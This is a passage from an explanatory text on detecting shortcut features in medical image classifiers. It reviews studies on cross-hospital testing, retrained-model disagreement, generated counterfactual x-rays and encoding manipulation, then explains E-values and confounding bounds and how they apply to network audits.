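None of these counts measures how much the hidden feature matters to the diagnosis. A feature could dominate the network's scores but barely change the count if it were only slightly connected with beans. A count of 560 could also come from a shift in the scores too small to change any patient's treatment. To measure the feature's effect, the auditors would have to change the feature itself, or at least the source of the x-rays.

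## Changing the input or the source of the data

An auditor can test a lung-infection classifier for unnamed shortcuts by running it on images from a new hospital. Infected lungs look much the same anywhere, but scanners, markings on the images and the mix of patients differ. If the classifier does worse at the new hospital, it may have relied on something that accompanied the disease only at the old one. The auditor needs labelled images from the new hospital but doesn't have to guess what the shortcut is.

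*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest x-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a group of hospitals in Indiana. A network trained on images from both NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two sources, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana.

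Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's x-rays and 1.2% of NIH's, so ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image gives an AUC of 0.861 from the hospital alone. A network trained to recognise the hospital identified it correctly for more than 99.9% of the images from each. When Zech and colleagues tested the pneumonia network separately on each hospital it was trained on, where recognising the hospital doesn't help, its AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. The network did no worse in Indiana, where its AUC was 0.815. The gap between that and its AUC of 0.931 on the pooled Mount Sinai and NIH images arose because the pooled score was inflated.

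Mount Sinai's patients may also have been more visibly ill, which would make some of the pooled score legitimate. To isolate the effect of prevalence, the researchers drew 10,000 patients from each hospital and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5%, but varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
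|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The better the hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the network did on x-rays from the hospitals it was trained on, but it did no better on x-rays from Indiana. The AUCs in Indiana even seem to fall, although only 39 x-rays there showed pneumonia, so each AUC could be off by about 0.09.

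"Hospital" is a named concept, but most of the visual features that identified a hospital had no names. Some images contained a metal marker that technicians place beside the patient, but when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Within Mount Sinai, a network could also distinguish portable x-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy. Pneumonia was more common on the wards. The researchers noticed only when they looked through the images by hand that the emergency department's machines came from another manufacturer and that its images were stored with light and dark reversed.

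### Other causes of a drop, and shortcuts that cause none

Scores can fall at a new hospital for reasons unrelated to shortcuts. Patients there may have milder disease, or the staff may label images differently. At Mount Sinai, for example, an x-ray was labeled positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. Unfamiliar image quality can also lower scores. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports that networks trained on clean data, with no planted shortcut, did significantly worse on test images corrupted with noise.

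DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, tried to rule out such explanations. They trained networks on 408 Covid x-rays, collected from scientific publications and websites, and on NIH x-rays of patients without Covid. The networks lost about half of their predictive performance on x-rays from Valencia, Spain. Simpler networks lost just as much, so model complexity did not explain the drop. The published Covid images might have shown unusually obvious disease, whereas the Valencia labels came from laboratory tests. The researchers therefore relabelled the Valencia images, counting one as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of Covid, but the performance gap remained.

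These checks are evidence of a shortcut, but they don't rule out a general difficulty with unfamiliar images. For better evidence, the researchers took one x-ray with Covid and one without, and swapped the small markers that indicate the patient's left or right side. The network's odds of Covid fell by a factor of about 280 for the first image and rose by a factor of about a million for the second. As a negative control, the researchers also swapped random patches of the same size 1,000 times. None of these swaps lowered the first image's odds as much, and only four raised the second's more. This shows directly that the network relied on the markers, but only for one pair of images and for a feature the researchers had already picked out.

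A network can also rely on a shortcut and still perform well on data from every source. *Navigating Shortcuts* distinguishes correlations that exist in the world from those created by how the data were collected. Testing on images from a new hospital can break the link between Covid and a particular image archive, but not the link between collapsed lungs and the chest drains used to treat them. Zech and colleagues point out that a network relying on drains might therefore perform well at other hospitals too. To catch this shortcut, an auditor needs images taken before treatment.

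DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the x-ray at new hospitals. Some of the performance that remained in Valencia could therefore also have come from shortcuts. They conclude that genuine signs of Covid accounted for only a minority of the original performance. This conclusion is plausible, but they did not measure how much of the remaining half depended on sex, direction or posture.

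### Disagreement between retrained copies

An auditor who can retrain a network can also look for shortcuts by comparing the copies, which requires no vocabulary of concepts. Training starts from random weights and processes the data in a random order, so each run gives a slightly different network. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed that copies with almost identical scores on the usual test can behave very differently on other data. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many such networks and the usual test does not show which one has learned the intended rule.

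Researchers trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50, changing only the random seed. The copies' accuracy on ordinary photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the standard deviation was 2.4 points. The copies also disagreed more on ObjectNet, a collection of images that show familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. Two copies gave different answers for 51% of its images, compared with 25% of ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object.

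The 51% overstates the difference in what the copies had learned. Their accuracy on ObjectNet was only 26%, and two networks that are usually wrong will often disagree because there are many wrong answers. A test on eye photographs gives clearer evidence. Ten copies of a network for diagnosing diabetic eye disease varied more in AUC on images from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test set. For two of the copies, the researchers also compared predicted probabilities with how often patients had the disease. The two copies gave closely matching results on all four familiar types of camera but markedly different results on the new one.

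The auditor can compare the copies' answers without saying what distinguishes the new camera's images. The comparison also doesn't require diagnoses, which is an advantage over testing at another hospital. The images on which the copies disagree most are a sensible place to start looking for a cause. But disagreement doesn't identify the feature responsible or show which copy, if any, uses the intended feature.

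Copies can also rely on the same shortcut to different degrees. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of the language model BERT to judge how similar two sentences are. All scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on the usual test. The researchers then measured whether each version rated sentences about a profession, such as nursing, as closer to sentences about a woman than to sentences about a man, and compared the results with the share of women in each profession. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the versions. They had to name the shortcut for this test, because they built the test sentences around gender.

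Agreement between copies, however, is no evidence that a shortcut is absent. Some networks for diagnosing skin cancer relied on ink that doctors had drawn around suspicious moles. The ink could reflect things the doctor knew that the photograph did not show, so every copy would have to use it to get the best possible score on such data. Comparing copies therefore helps mainly with shortcuts that a network does not need for the best score. Copies are most likely to disagree when the shortcut and the intended evidence rarely occur apart in the training data, a problem that D'Amour and colleagues call a lack of positivity, also known as poor overlap.

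### Generated images

Auditors can use image generators to make changes that would be difficult by hand. One approach requires only two groups of images, without a suspected feature. DeGrave and colleagues trained one network to make x-rays without Covid look like x-rays with it, and another to do the reverse. Two further networks were trained to distinguish the altered images from real ones, which pushed the first two to alter anything that separated the groups. The researchers also penalised the first two networks if converting an image to the other group and back did not restore the original.

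The alterations changed the cloudiness of the lungs, which is a genuine sign of Covid, but also the side markers and the brightness of the image borders. The diagnostic networks reliably assigned the altered images to the opposite group, so the alterations included most of what those networks relied on. However, the visible changes may not be the ones that mattered, because a pattern too faint to see can change a classifier's answer, as Ilyas and colleagues showed. The method can therefore capture an unnamed feature in an edited image without making it recognisable to the person comparing the pictures.

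If the auditor suspects a particular feature, a generator can add or remove it. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (Weng, Pegios and colleagues, 2023) does this with a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise in small steps. The program adds noise to an x-ray and then removes it, while a separate classifier guides each step towards an image without, for example, a pacemaker. A mask, recalculated during the process, confines the changes to a small part of the image. The auditor then compares the diagnostic network's scores before and after the change. The auditor must be able to name the feature and supply labelled examples, because the guiding classifier has to learn to recognise it.

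To test the method, they trained networks on datasets in which 100%, 75% or 50% of the positive cases contained the shortcut. At 50%, the shortcut was equally common among the negative cases, so it did not help the networks tell the two apart. The table gives the average size of the change in a network's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the program added or removed the feature.

| Task | Feature edited | Trained at 100% | 75% | 50% |
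|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | Pacemaker | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Collapsed lung | Chest drain | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Malignant mole | Ruler | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Age, from a face | Smile | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.14 |

The changes grew with the strength of the shortcut, as expected. But editing a pacemaker moved scores by 0.12 even in the network whose training data contained no pacemaker shortcut, so a change of that size in a single network would be hard to interpret. Averaging the changes with their signs is more informative because unsystematic effects cancel out. In the network trained at 100%, removing pacemakers shifted scores by 0.40 on average, and adding them shifted scores by 0.26 in the opposite direction. In the network trained at 50%, these shifts were 0.01 and 0.02.

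In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) built a program that edits x-rays according to a written instruction. The auditor has to name the feature but doesn't need a new classifier for it. Radiologists judged 93% of 800 edited images realistic. For six of the eight findings tested, they saw the requested finding in at least 89% of the edits. Cooke and colleagues then added one finding at a time to normal x-rays and ran four existing diagnostic models on the edited images.

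Adding one disease often raised the scores for others. When the program added a lung mass, Ark+, the model least affected overall, ranked the image 20 to 58 percentiles higher for every other finding. The researchers take this as evidence that the models use signs of one disease as a shortcut to another. The evidence is weak for an enlarged heart, because a model that reported one in the edited images was often right. For most other findings, radiologists saw an enlarged heart in 35% to 50% of the images edited to show that finding, and they saw one in 92% of the images edited to show fluid in the lungs. A higher score for hernia after an edit that adds fluid is stronger evidence, because the radiologists found few medically unrelated additions.

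Training a new network on both real and edited images reduced these effects. On new NIH images, its AUC for fluid in the lungs was 0.90, compared with 0.77 for a similar network trained only on real images. But the new network had apparently learned a new shortcut from the edits. Each edited image had exactly one added finding, and the network tended to underestimate one disease when another was present.

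### Changing what a network encodes

Auditors can change the network instead of the image. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) varied how strongly diagnostic networks encoded a patient's age. They gave each network a second output that predicted age. Training adjusted the shared layers to make this prediction easier in some networks and harder in others. They trained 125 networks, using five random seeds for each of 25 settings.

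For each network, the researchers measured how accurately a new final layer could predict age from the internal state, and how much the rates of correct and false alarms changed with patients' age. If these rates vary more with age in networks that encode age more strongly, age is probably acting as a shortcut. They tested this for fluid around the lungs, using the original data and two altered versions, and then for acne in photographs of skin. In the table, a negative correlation means that networks with less information about age had more equal error rates.

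| Training data | Age gap between patients with and without the condition | Correlation | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid, original | 3 years | −0.22 | 0.016 |
| Fluid, gap increased | 11 years | −0.67 | below 0.001 |
| Fluid, gap removed | about 0 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Acne | 19 years | −0.18 | 0.075 |

Brown and colleagues conclude that the original networks for fluid used age as a shortcut and that the acne networks did not. The first two altered versions support the method well, since the correlation rose when they strengthened the link with age and vanished when they removed it. The contrast with acne is less convincing because the two correlations, −0.22 and −0.18, are almost the same size, even though their *p*-values fall on opposite sides of the conventional threshold of 0.05.

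Their clearest result is that networks can encode age about equally well yet differ greatly in how unequally they treat patients. Among networks from which age could be read with an average error of 8.5 to 9.5 years, error rates differed by about 1.6% per decade of patients' age in those trained without an age gap, and by 47% in those trained with the larger gap.

In the same test, networks for detecting an enlarged heart had more unequal error rates when they encoded race more strongly (correlation 0.47). This is better evidence of a racial shortcut than a comparison of networks that differ in many ways, because the researchers deliberately varied the encoding. Still, the test requires a recorded attribute, such as age or race, and training a new set of networks. It can show that a training procedure tends to produce a shortcut, but not how much a particular trained network relies on it.

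In *SHORTKIT-ML*, Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) combined more than 20 detection methods in one software package. They tested 13 that need only a model's internal representation of each image, the correct labels and attributes such as sex, age or race. The package counts how many methods detect a given attribute. In simulated data with no shortcut, three methods always reported one. Requiring at least seven of the 12 methods usable on these data to agree eliminated the false alarms.

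On chest x-rays from Stanford, six to eight of the 13 methods detected sex, depending on the model, and six or seven detected age and race. Without the three unreliable methods, the counts fell to three to five of ten for sex and three or four for age and race. On x-rays from Boston, the counts never exceeded six, even with all 13 methods included. Cajas and colleagues treat these results as consistent evidence of demographic encoding, but the Boston counts are below the seven-method threshold that worked in simulation. The count can also be low when an attribute is strongly encoded. In one Boston model, a simple classifier could identify patients' sex almost perfectly, though only six methods detected it.

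All these results concern what a network encodes rather than what it relies on. Combining methods does not help find unnamed features if all the methods search for the same labelled attributes. For example, thirteen methods that test for sex, age and race could agree completely and still miss a pattern left by a particular scanner.

### What else an edit changes

As Goyal and colleagues warned, a generator can change more than the auditor asked for. Write *f*(*c*, *u*) for the network's score on an image with named concept *c* and unnamed feature *u*. If an edit changes *c* to *c*′ but also changes *u* to *u*′, the measured effect is

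*f*(*c*′, *u*′) − *f*(*c*, *u*) = [*f*(*c*′, *u*) − *f*(*c*, *u*)] + [*f*(*c*′, *u*′) − *f*(*c*′, *u*)].

The first bracket is the effect the auditor wants to measure, and the second is the effect of the accompanying change. Suppose a generator has learned what chest drains look like from x-rays taken with portable machines. When it adds a drain, it also adds the graininess typical of those machines. If the drain raises the network's score by 0.05 and the graininess raises it by 0.20, the auditor measures 0.25 and attributes all of it to the drain. If the graininess instead lowered the score by 0.05, the auditor would measure zero and miss both effects.

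Weng and colleagues trained their steering classifier for medical images only on patients with the disease, so that it would be less likely to confuse the shortcut with the disease itself. Their masks keep most of the image unchanged, but cannot separate a drain from graininess in the same spot. Cooke and colleagues warn that their edits may include changes too subtle for radiologists to see. Retraining a network to encode less about race can have similar side effects.

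An auditor could use these side effects to look for unnamed features. After the generator adds a drain, the auditor copies the original pixels back over it and runs the network again. If the score stays high, the network is responding to something the generator changed elsewhere in the image. That could be a real property of x-rays from portable machines or a trace left by the software. To tell which, the auditor can have the generator reproduce the original x-ray without adding anything. If the score rises by the same amount, the network is probably reacting to that trace, and the result is not evidence of how it scores real patients' x-rays.

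## E-values: how strong a hidden feature would have to be

If an auditor can't change a named concept without changing other parts of the image, the remaining evidence is that the model flags images that contain the concept more often than images that don't. An unnamed feature that often appears with the concept could produce this association by itself. Epidemiologists with the same problem calculate how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain an association they found.

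The method grew out of the argument over whether smoking causes lung cancer. Studies in the 1950s found that smokers had about ten times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers, and the statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that a gene might cause both smoking and cancer. In 1959, Jerome Cornfield and colleagues replied that a gene responsible for a ninefold difference in risk would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers, so even if every smoker carried it, at most 11% of non-smokers could carry it. Because nobody had found a factor that closely tied to smoking, they argued that confounding alone could not explain the association.

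To see why the gene must be so unevenly distributed, suppose that smoking is harmless and that the gene multiplies the risk of cancer by *b*. If a share *p*₁ of smokers and a share *p*₀ of non-smokers carry the gene, the ratio of the two groups' risks is

[1 + (*b* − 1)*p*₁] / [1 + (*b* − 1)*p*₀].

When the gene is more common among smokers, this fraction grows with *b* but never exceeds *p*₁/*p*₀. So however deadly the gene is, it can't produce a ninefold difference in risk unless it is at least nine times as common among smokers as among nonsmokers.

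### The largest bias a hidden factor can cause

Cornfield's condition allows for a gene of unlimited strength. Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, derived a tighter bound that uses both links. Let *a* be the number of times more common the gene is among smokers, so that *p*₀ = *p*₁/*a*. For fixed *a* and *b*, the fraction above is largest when every smoker carries the gene. Setting *p*₁ = 1 and *p*₀ = 1/*a* gives the bias factor:

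*ab* / (*a* + *b* − 1).

The true risk ratio is therefore at least the observed ratio divided by this factor.

The same bound holds for a hidden factor with any number of levels, or for several factors together. Here *a* is the largest ratio of any level's frequency among exposed people to its frequency among unexposed people, and *b* is the largest ratio between the risks at any two levels within either group. In the proof, Ding and VanderWeele replace the population with an imaginary one that contains only the highest-risk and lowest-risk levels, mixed to give the same average risk. They then show that the highest-risk level can be at most *a* times as common among the exposed as among the unexposed, which reduces the problem to the case of a gene that people either have or lack.

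In the coffee study described earlier, 60% of coffee drinkers and 20% of non-drinkers smoked, so *a* = 3. Smoking raised the risk of lung disease from 1% to 10%, so *b* = 10. The bias factor is 30/12 = 2.5. Smoking produced a ratio of 2.29, slightly less than this maximum, because not every coffee drinker smoked.

### From the bound to the E-value

The investigators in the coffee study don't know *a* or *b*, because they never recorded smoking. VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, proposed reporting the smallest value that would be enough if the two were equal, and called it the E-value. Setting *a* = *b* = *E* and making the bias factor equal to the observed risk ratio *RR* gives

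*E*² / (2*E* − 1) = *RR*, or *E*² − 2*RR* · *E* + *RR* = 0.

This equation has two solutions, but one of them is below 1 whenever *RR* is above 1, so it can't be a ratio of the required kind. The other is

*E* = *RR* + √(*RR* × (*RR* − 1)).

For the coffee study's ratio of 2.29, the E-value is 4. This means that at least one of the confounder's two links must be at least fourfold. The other can be weaker, but the weaker it is, the stronger the first must be. The real confounder, for example, had ratios of 3 and 10.

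For smoking and lung cancer, Ding and VanderWeele used a study with a risk ratio of 10.73 and a 95% confidence interval from 8.02 to 14.36. The E-value is 10.73 + √(10.73 × 9.73) = 20.95. If a gene just met Cornfield's condition on both links, with a ratio of 10.73 for each, the bias factor would be 5.63 and the true risk ratio would still be at least 1.91. The newer bound therefore makes Fisher's hypothesis even less plausible than Cornfield's argument did.

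An estimate may also be too high by chance, so VanderWeele and Ding recommend calculating a second E-value for the confidence limit closer to 1. For smoking, that limit is 8.02, which gives an E-value of 8.02 + √(8.02 × 7.02) = 15.52. If the interval includes 1, the second E-value is 1, because the data are compatible with no effect even without a confounder. If the risk ratio is below 1, the investigator takes its reciprocal before applying the formula.

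Their other examples concern feeding babies:

| Association | Observed ratio (95% interval) | E-value, estimate | E-value, limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula feeding and infant death from respiratory infection | 3.9 (1.8 to 8.7) | 7.26 | 3.0 |
| Breastfeeding and the mother's risk of ovarian cancer | 0.5 (0.3 to 0.8) | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| Breastfeeding and childhood leukaemia | 0.80 (0.71 to 0.91) | 1.8 | 1.4 |

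Chance is a less likely explanation for the leukaemia result (*p* < 0.001) than for the ovarian cancer result (*p* = 0.006), but a much weaker confounder could explain the leukaemia result. A larger study can make a *p*-value arbitrarily small, but not an E-value, which depends on the size of the association.

The respiratory study did not record whether mothers smoked. If smoking were twice as common among mothers who used formula and raised the risk of death fourfold, the bias factor would be 1.6. Adjusting for smoking could then reduce the ratio from 3.9 to no lower than 2.4, so smoking would not explain the whole association.

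### Objections and replies

Ioannidis, Tan and Blum (2019), in *Limitations and misinterpretations of E-values for sensitivity analyses of observational studies*, object that an E-value adds no information to the estimate it comes from. Except when the risk ratio is close to 1, the E-value is almost a linear function of it, roughly twice the ratio, minus 0.5. For a risk ratio of 3, this approximation gives 5.5, and the exact E-value is 5.45.

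*Technical Considerations in the Use of the E-Value* (VanderWeele, Ding and Mathur, 2019) accepts that the E-value only re-expresses the estimate, but argues that its scale is more useful. It compares two imaginary studies that both find a risk ratio of 1.18, with lower limits of 1.04 and 1.12. Most readers would treat them as similar evidence, but the E-values for the limits are 1.24 and 1.49, and a confounder with two links of 1.49 is considerably rarer than one with two links of 1.24. This defence is fair, but it works only for readers who know how strong confounders in that field tend to be.

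Ioannidis and colleagues also say that no general rule can separate large E-values from small ones. The E-value's inventors agree and have never proposed a cut-off. VanderWeele and colleagues explain that an E-value of 2 is more reassuring in a study of deaths from all causes than in a study of suicide, which has several known risk factors with ratios of 5 or even 10. Some researchers use a cut-off anyway. *Geotemporospatial and causal inferential epidemiological overview and survey of USA cannabis* describes 1.25 as a threshold typically required of potentially causal effects, but a risk ratio of only 1.05 is enough to reach it.

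Another objection is that calculating E-values automatically gives researchers an excuse not to think seriously about confounding. *Use of E-values for addressing confounding in observational studies* (Blum, Tan and Ioannidis, 2020) found 87 papers that reported a total of 516 E-values. Only 14 of the papers concluded that confounding probably threatened any of their main conclusions. This is consistent with the objection, but it may also be because researchers with robust results are more willing to report E-values.

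VanderWeele and Mathur (2020), in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, find other faults in the papers from the same survey. Only 34 of the 87 papers named a specific unmeasured confounder, and 33 gave an E-value for the estimate alone. But of 69 comparison papers without E-values from the same journals, 52 did not discuss unmeasured confounding at all. VanderWeele and Mathur want authors to name likely confounders and to compare the E-value with the strength of factors they did measure. The survey gives some support to both sides, since routinely reporting an E-value may be better than not discussing unmeasured confounding and still discourage further thought.

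No version of the calculation can show whether a confounder of the required strength exists. For example, the coffee study's E-value would still be 4 if nobody smoked and coffee caused lung disease.

A hidden factor with many levels poses another difficulty, because *a* and *b* are the largest ratios between any two levels. VanderWeele and colleagues constructed a case in which *a* is infinite and *b* is 55.6, but the confounder distorts the risk ratio by a factor of only 1.05. The enormous ratios come from extreme levels that almost nobody has. Grouping the levels into five categories reduces *a* to 2.17 and *b* to 1.55, and adjusting for those categories gives a result within 1% of the truth. VanderWeele and colleagues suggest judging an E-value against such a simplified confounder. They also concede that several confounders acting together could plausibly reach ratios that would be surprising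 for one. VanderWeele and Mathur say that in such cases even a large E-value provides little evidence of causation.

### Language models as judges of plausibility

Someone has to decide whether a confounder of the required strength is plausible. In *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference*, Xiang, Zhang and Feng (2026) tested whether language models could help. They gave ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini the exposure, outcome, measured confounders and estimated effect for each of 11 results from four published studies. The studies covered smoking and lung scarring, weight loss and back pain, drugs for Alzheimer's disease, and industrial pollutants and high blood pressure. The models had to calculate the E-value, rate how likely an unmeasured confounder was to explain the association ("unlikely", "possibly" or "highly likely"), and suggest three possible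 unmeasured confounders.

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini calculated all 11 E-values correctly without being given the formula, while DeepSeek was off by up to 0.23. DeepSeek also answered "possibly" every time, whereas the other three models' answers broadly followed the size of the E-value. All three answered "unlikely" for the pollutants, which had an E-value of 4.25, and Claude answered "highly likely" for every E-value below 1.4.

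Xiang and colleagues consider these judgements appropriate. But the models were instructed to consider the size of the E-value, so a model could produce the same pattern by sorting the numbers. Ioannidis and colleagues warn against this kind of automatic use. A better test would use associations that later experiments had confirmed or refuted, and check whether the models' judgements predicted those results.

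The suggested confounders are more useful. For smoking and lung scarring, all four models proposed genetic susceptibility and workplace hazards such as dust, neither of which the original study had measured. For the pollutants, Claude suggested how often people ate fish and where it came from. An auditor examining an x-ray network could ask a language model for a similar list, which might remind them of chest drains or portable machines. But every item would have an ordinary name, so the list can add overlooked concepts to an explanation vocabulary but can't supply a feature that nobody has words for.

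### An E-value for a named sign

Suppose a network flags chest x-rays for urgent review. It flags 30% of the images that contain a named sign, such as a cloudy patch in the lung, and 10% of those that don't. The risk ratio is 3 and the E-value is 5.45. With 1,000 images of each kind, the lower confidence limit for the risk ratio is about 2.4, and its E-value is 4.3.

The "exposure" is now the sign, and the "disease" is a flag from the network. The first ratio, *a*, is how many times more common the hidden feature is in images with the sign. The second, *b*, is how many times more often the network flags images with the feature, among images that are alike as regards the sign. These pairs would be just strong enough to explain the ratio of 3 if the network ignored the sign completely:

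| Feature is this many times as common with the sign (*a*) | Network must flag it this many times as often (*b*) |
|---|---|
| 3.5 | 15 |
| 4 | 9 |
| 5.45 | 5.45 |
| 10 | 3.9 |

Now suppose the feature is a faint grain left by portable scanners, and both ratios are 4. The bias factor is 16/7 = 2.29, so the sign's own ratio is at least 3/2.29 = 1.31. The grain could account for much of the association but not all of it.

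The auditor can tighten this bound if they know how common the grain is. If it appears in 60% of images with the sign and 15% of the others, and makes a flag four times as likely in both groups, the actual bias is (1 + 3 × 0.60) / (1 + 3 × 0.15) = 1.93. The sign's own ratio is then 1.55. The general bound is lower because it allows for the worst case, in which every image with the sign also has the grain.

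These calculations support two conclusions. First, any hidden feature able to explain away the sign's apparent role must have a bias factor of at least 3. As Ding and VanderWeele point out, a conclusion of this kind requires no assumptions about the hidden feature. Second, the sign's own ratio is at least 1.31, assuming that neither *a* nor *b* exceeds 4. That assumption is hard to defend for a feature that nobody can describe.

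Both statements limit what could explain away the named sign's apparent role, but neither shows whether the network uses an unnamed feature. Suppose the network relies heavily on the grain, but the grain is equally common in images with and without the sign. Then *a* = 1, so the bias factor is 1 however large *b* is, and the sign's risk ratio and E-value are the same as if the network ignored the grain. Every named concept can therefore have a high E-value even when an unnamed shortcut drives many of the network's decisions.

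The E-value also depends on which outcome the auditor counts. The network leaves 70% of images with the sign unflagged, and 90% of those without it. Dividing 90 by 70 gives a ratio of 1.29 and an E-value of only 1.89 from the same data. The two E-values are consistent because *b* now compares rates of being left unflagged, but a reader who saw only one of them could get a very different impression. In a study of a rare disease, the natural choice is to count the cases, but a network's flags depend on a chosen threshold, and moving it changes the ratio. An auditor should therefore use the hospital's threshold and report both E-values. For raw scores, bounds based on explained variance avoid the need to choose a threshold.

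### Why large E-values reassure less in an audit

VanderWeele and Ding note that twofold or threefold effects are "not particularly common" in biomedical and social research, and that factors affecting both exposure and outcome this strongly are probably rarer still. An E-value of 5.45 would be fairly reassuring in those fields. It is less reassuring for a neural network, because training favors whatever predicts the labels in the data. The network is likely to respond strongly to a hidden feature that is a strong predictor, which makes *b* large. The feature is also likely to be more common in images with genuine signs of the disease, since both accompany the disease, which makes *a* large too.

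A network's response to a feature can also be more extreme than the effect of most causes of disease. Suppose the grain appears in 60% of images with the sign and 20% of those without it, and the network flags half of the images with grain and none of the others, regardless of the sign. It will then flag 30% of the images with the sign and 10% of those without it, as in the example. Here *b* is infinite, because the network never flags an image without grain, so *a* = 3 is enough. For features like this, only Cornfield's original condition applies, and it is much easier to meet than an E-value of 5.45 suggests.

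If the hidden feature can be any combination of pixels, the bound can become useless. The rest of an image may fully determine whether the network flags it, and some combinations may occur only in images with the sign. If so, both ratios are infinite. VanderWeele and colleagues' remedy, grouping the levels of the confounder, might still work in principle, but an auditor can't check whether five categories are enough for a feature they can't identify.

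Real hospital records give some idea of how strong hidden features can be. *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) used 23,602 hip x-rays from 9,024 patients at Mount Sinai in New York. About 3% of the x-rays showed a fracture. The researchers trained models to predict from the image whether there was a fracture, five facts about the patient and 14 about the hospital's procedures. The models predicted all 20 better than chance. The AUC was 1.00 for the scanner's model, 0.98 for its manufacturer and 0.79 for whether the doctor had marked the request as a priority.

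Those scores show only that the image encodes the scanner. To measure the link with fractures, the researchers predicted fractures from the records alone. The hospital variables known when the x-ray was taken gave an AUC of 0.89, and the patient variables gave 0.79. The image alone gave 0.78, and adding it to the hospital variables did not improve the prediction.

They then tested the image model on groups of patients in which fractures were no longer associated with these variables. To form these groups, they matched each x-ray with a fracture to one without a fracture from as similar a patient as possible.

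| Test images | AUC for fracture |
|---|---|
| All test images | 0.78 |
| Equal numbers with and without a fracture, chosen at random | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Matched on all patient variables | 0.67 |
| Matched on patient and hospital variables | 0.52 |

The last score is no better than chance. Badgeley and colleagues conclude that the model predicted fractures through the patient and hospital variables rather than by detecting the fractures. Matching on age and sex alone, which an auditor might think of first, would have missed almost all of this.

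This is good evidence about that model, but weaker evidence that networks in general rely more on the scanner than on signs of a fracture. The researchers shrank the images to 299 by 299 pixels and processed them with a network trained on everyday photographs. They then reduced its output to ten numbers per image, and the scanner was the best single predictor of eight of the ten. These steps may have removed most of the detail about fractures, leaving the model few real signs to learn from. It also had only 572 x-rays with fractures to train on.

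Badgeley and colleagues ran the same test on another network, which William Gale and colleagues had built with x-rays from Adelaide. Its AUC was 0.99 both on randomly chosen images and after matching. Gale's team had trained it on about twice as many images, each cropped to the hip joint and kept at a much higher resolution. The Adelaide records contained fewer variables to match on, but the result shows that a network trained on hospital data doesn't have to depend on such variables.

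The New York paper doesn't report risk ratios, but its AUC allows a rough comparison with the E-value. A yes-or-no feature present in 89% of x-rays with a fracture and 11% of the others would have an AUC of 0.89, the same as the hospital variables together, and would be 8.1 times as common in x-rays with a fracture. If the named sign in the earlier example were a visible fracture, *a* would be 8.1, and the network would need to flag images with the feature only about 4.6 times as often as images without it to produce the whole ratio of 3, so an E-value of 5.45 is not reassuring in data like these.

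An auditor can still use the calculation if they first match on everything the hospital recorded, as Badgeley and colleagues did, and compute the E-value for whatever association remains. They can then compare it with the strength of the recorded variables, as VanderWeele and Mathur advise. Suppose the type of scanner has ratios of 4 and 6 in the hospital's own data. An unrecorded feature of similar strength would be unsurprising, and its bias factor would be about 24/9 = 2.67. Such a feature could fully explain a remaining ratio of 2, but not quite a ratio of 3.

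The bound becomes more informative about unnamed features when an auditor combines it with a negative control. In the knee x-ray audit, the negative control is eating beans, which can't affect what a knee looks like. Suppose that, after matching on every named concept, the network flags 24% of people who avoid beans and 20% of people who eat them, a ratio of 1.2. Since the true effect is zero, a hidden influence must account for the whole ratio if the matching succeeded and chance isn't responsible. The formulas then give a minimum for its strength. Both of its ratios must be at least 1.2, and at least one must be 1.2 + √(1.2 × 0.2) = 1.69 or more.

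The true value could be far above this minimum, since the feature may be only loosely linked to eating beans. With 1,000 people in each group, treated as separate samples, the lower confidence limit is about 1.02, which reduces the minimum for the larger ratio from 1.69 to 1.15. The auditor would have evidence of an unnamed feature and a minimum for its strength, but no upper limit and no description of the feature.

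## Omitted variable bounds for the effects of named concepts

Omitted variable bias is the error in an estimated effect caused by leaving a relevant variable out of the analysis. Economists and statisticians have studied it mainly in linear regression, where the outcome is a number rather than a yes or no. Bounds on this bias therefore suit a network's raw scores better than the E-value does.

Suppose a network scores chest x-rays by the rule

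*f* = 0.2*c* + 1.0*u*,

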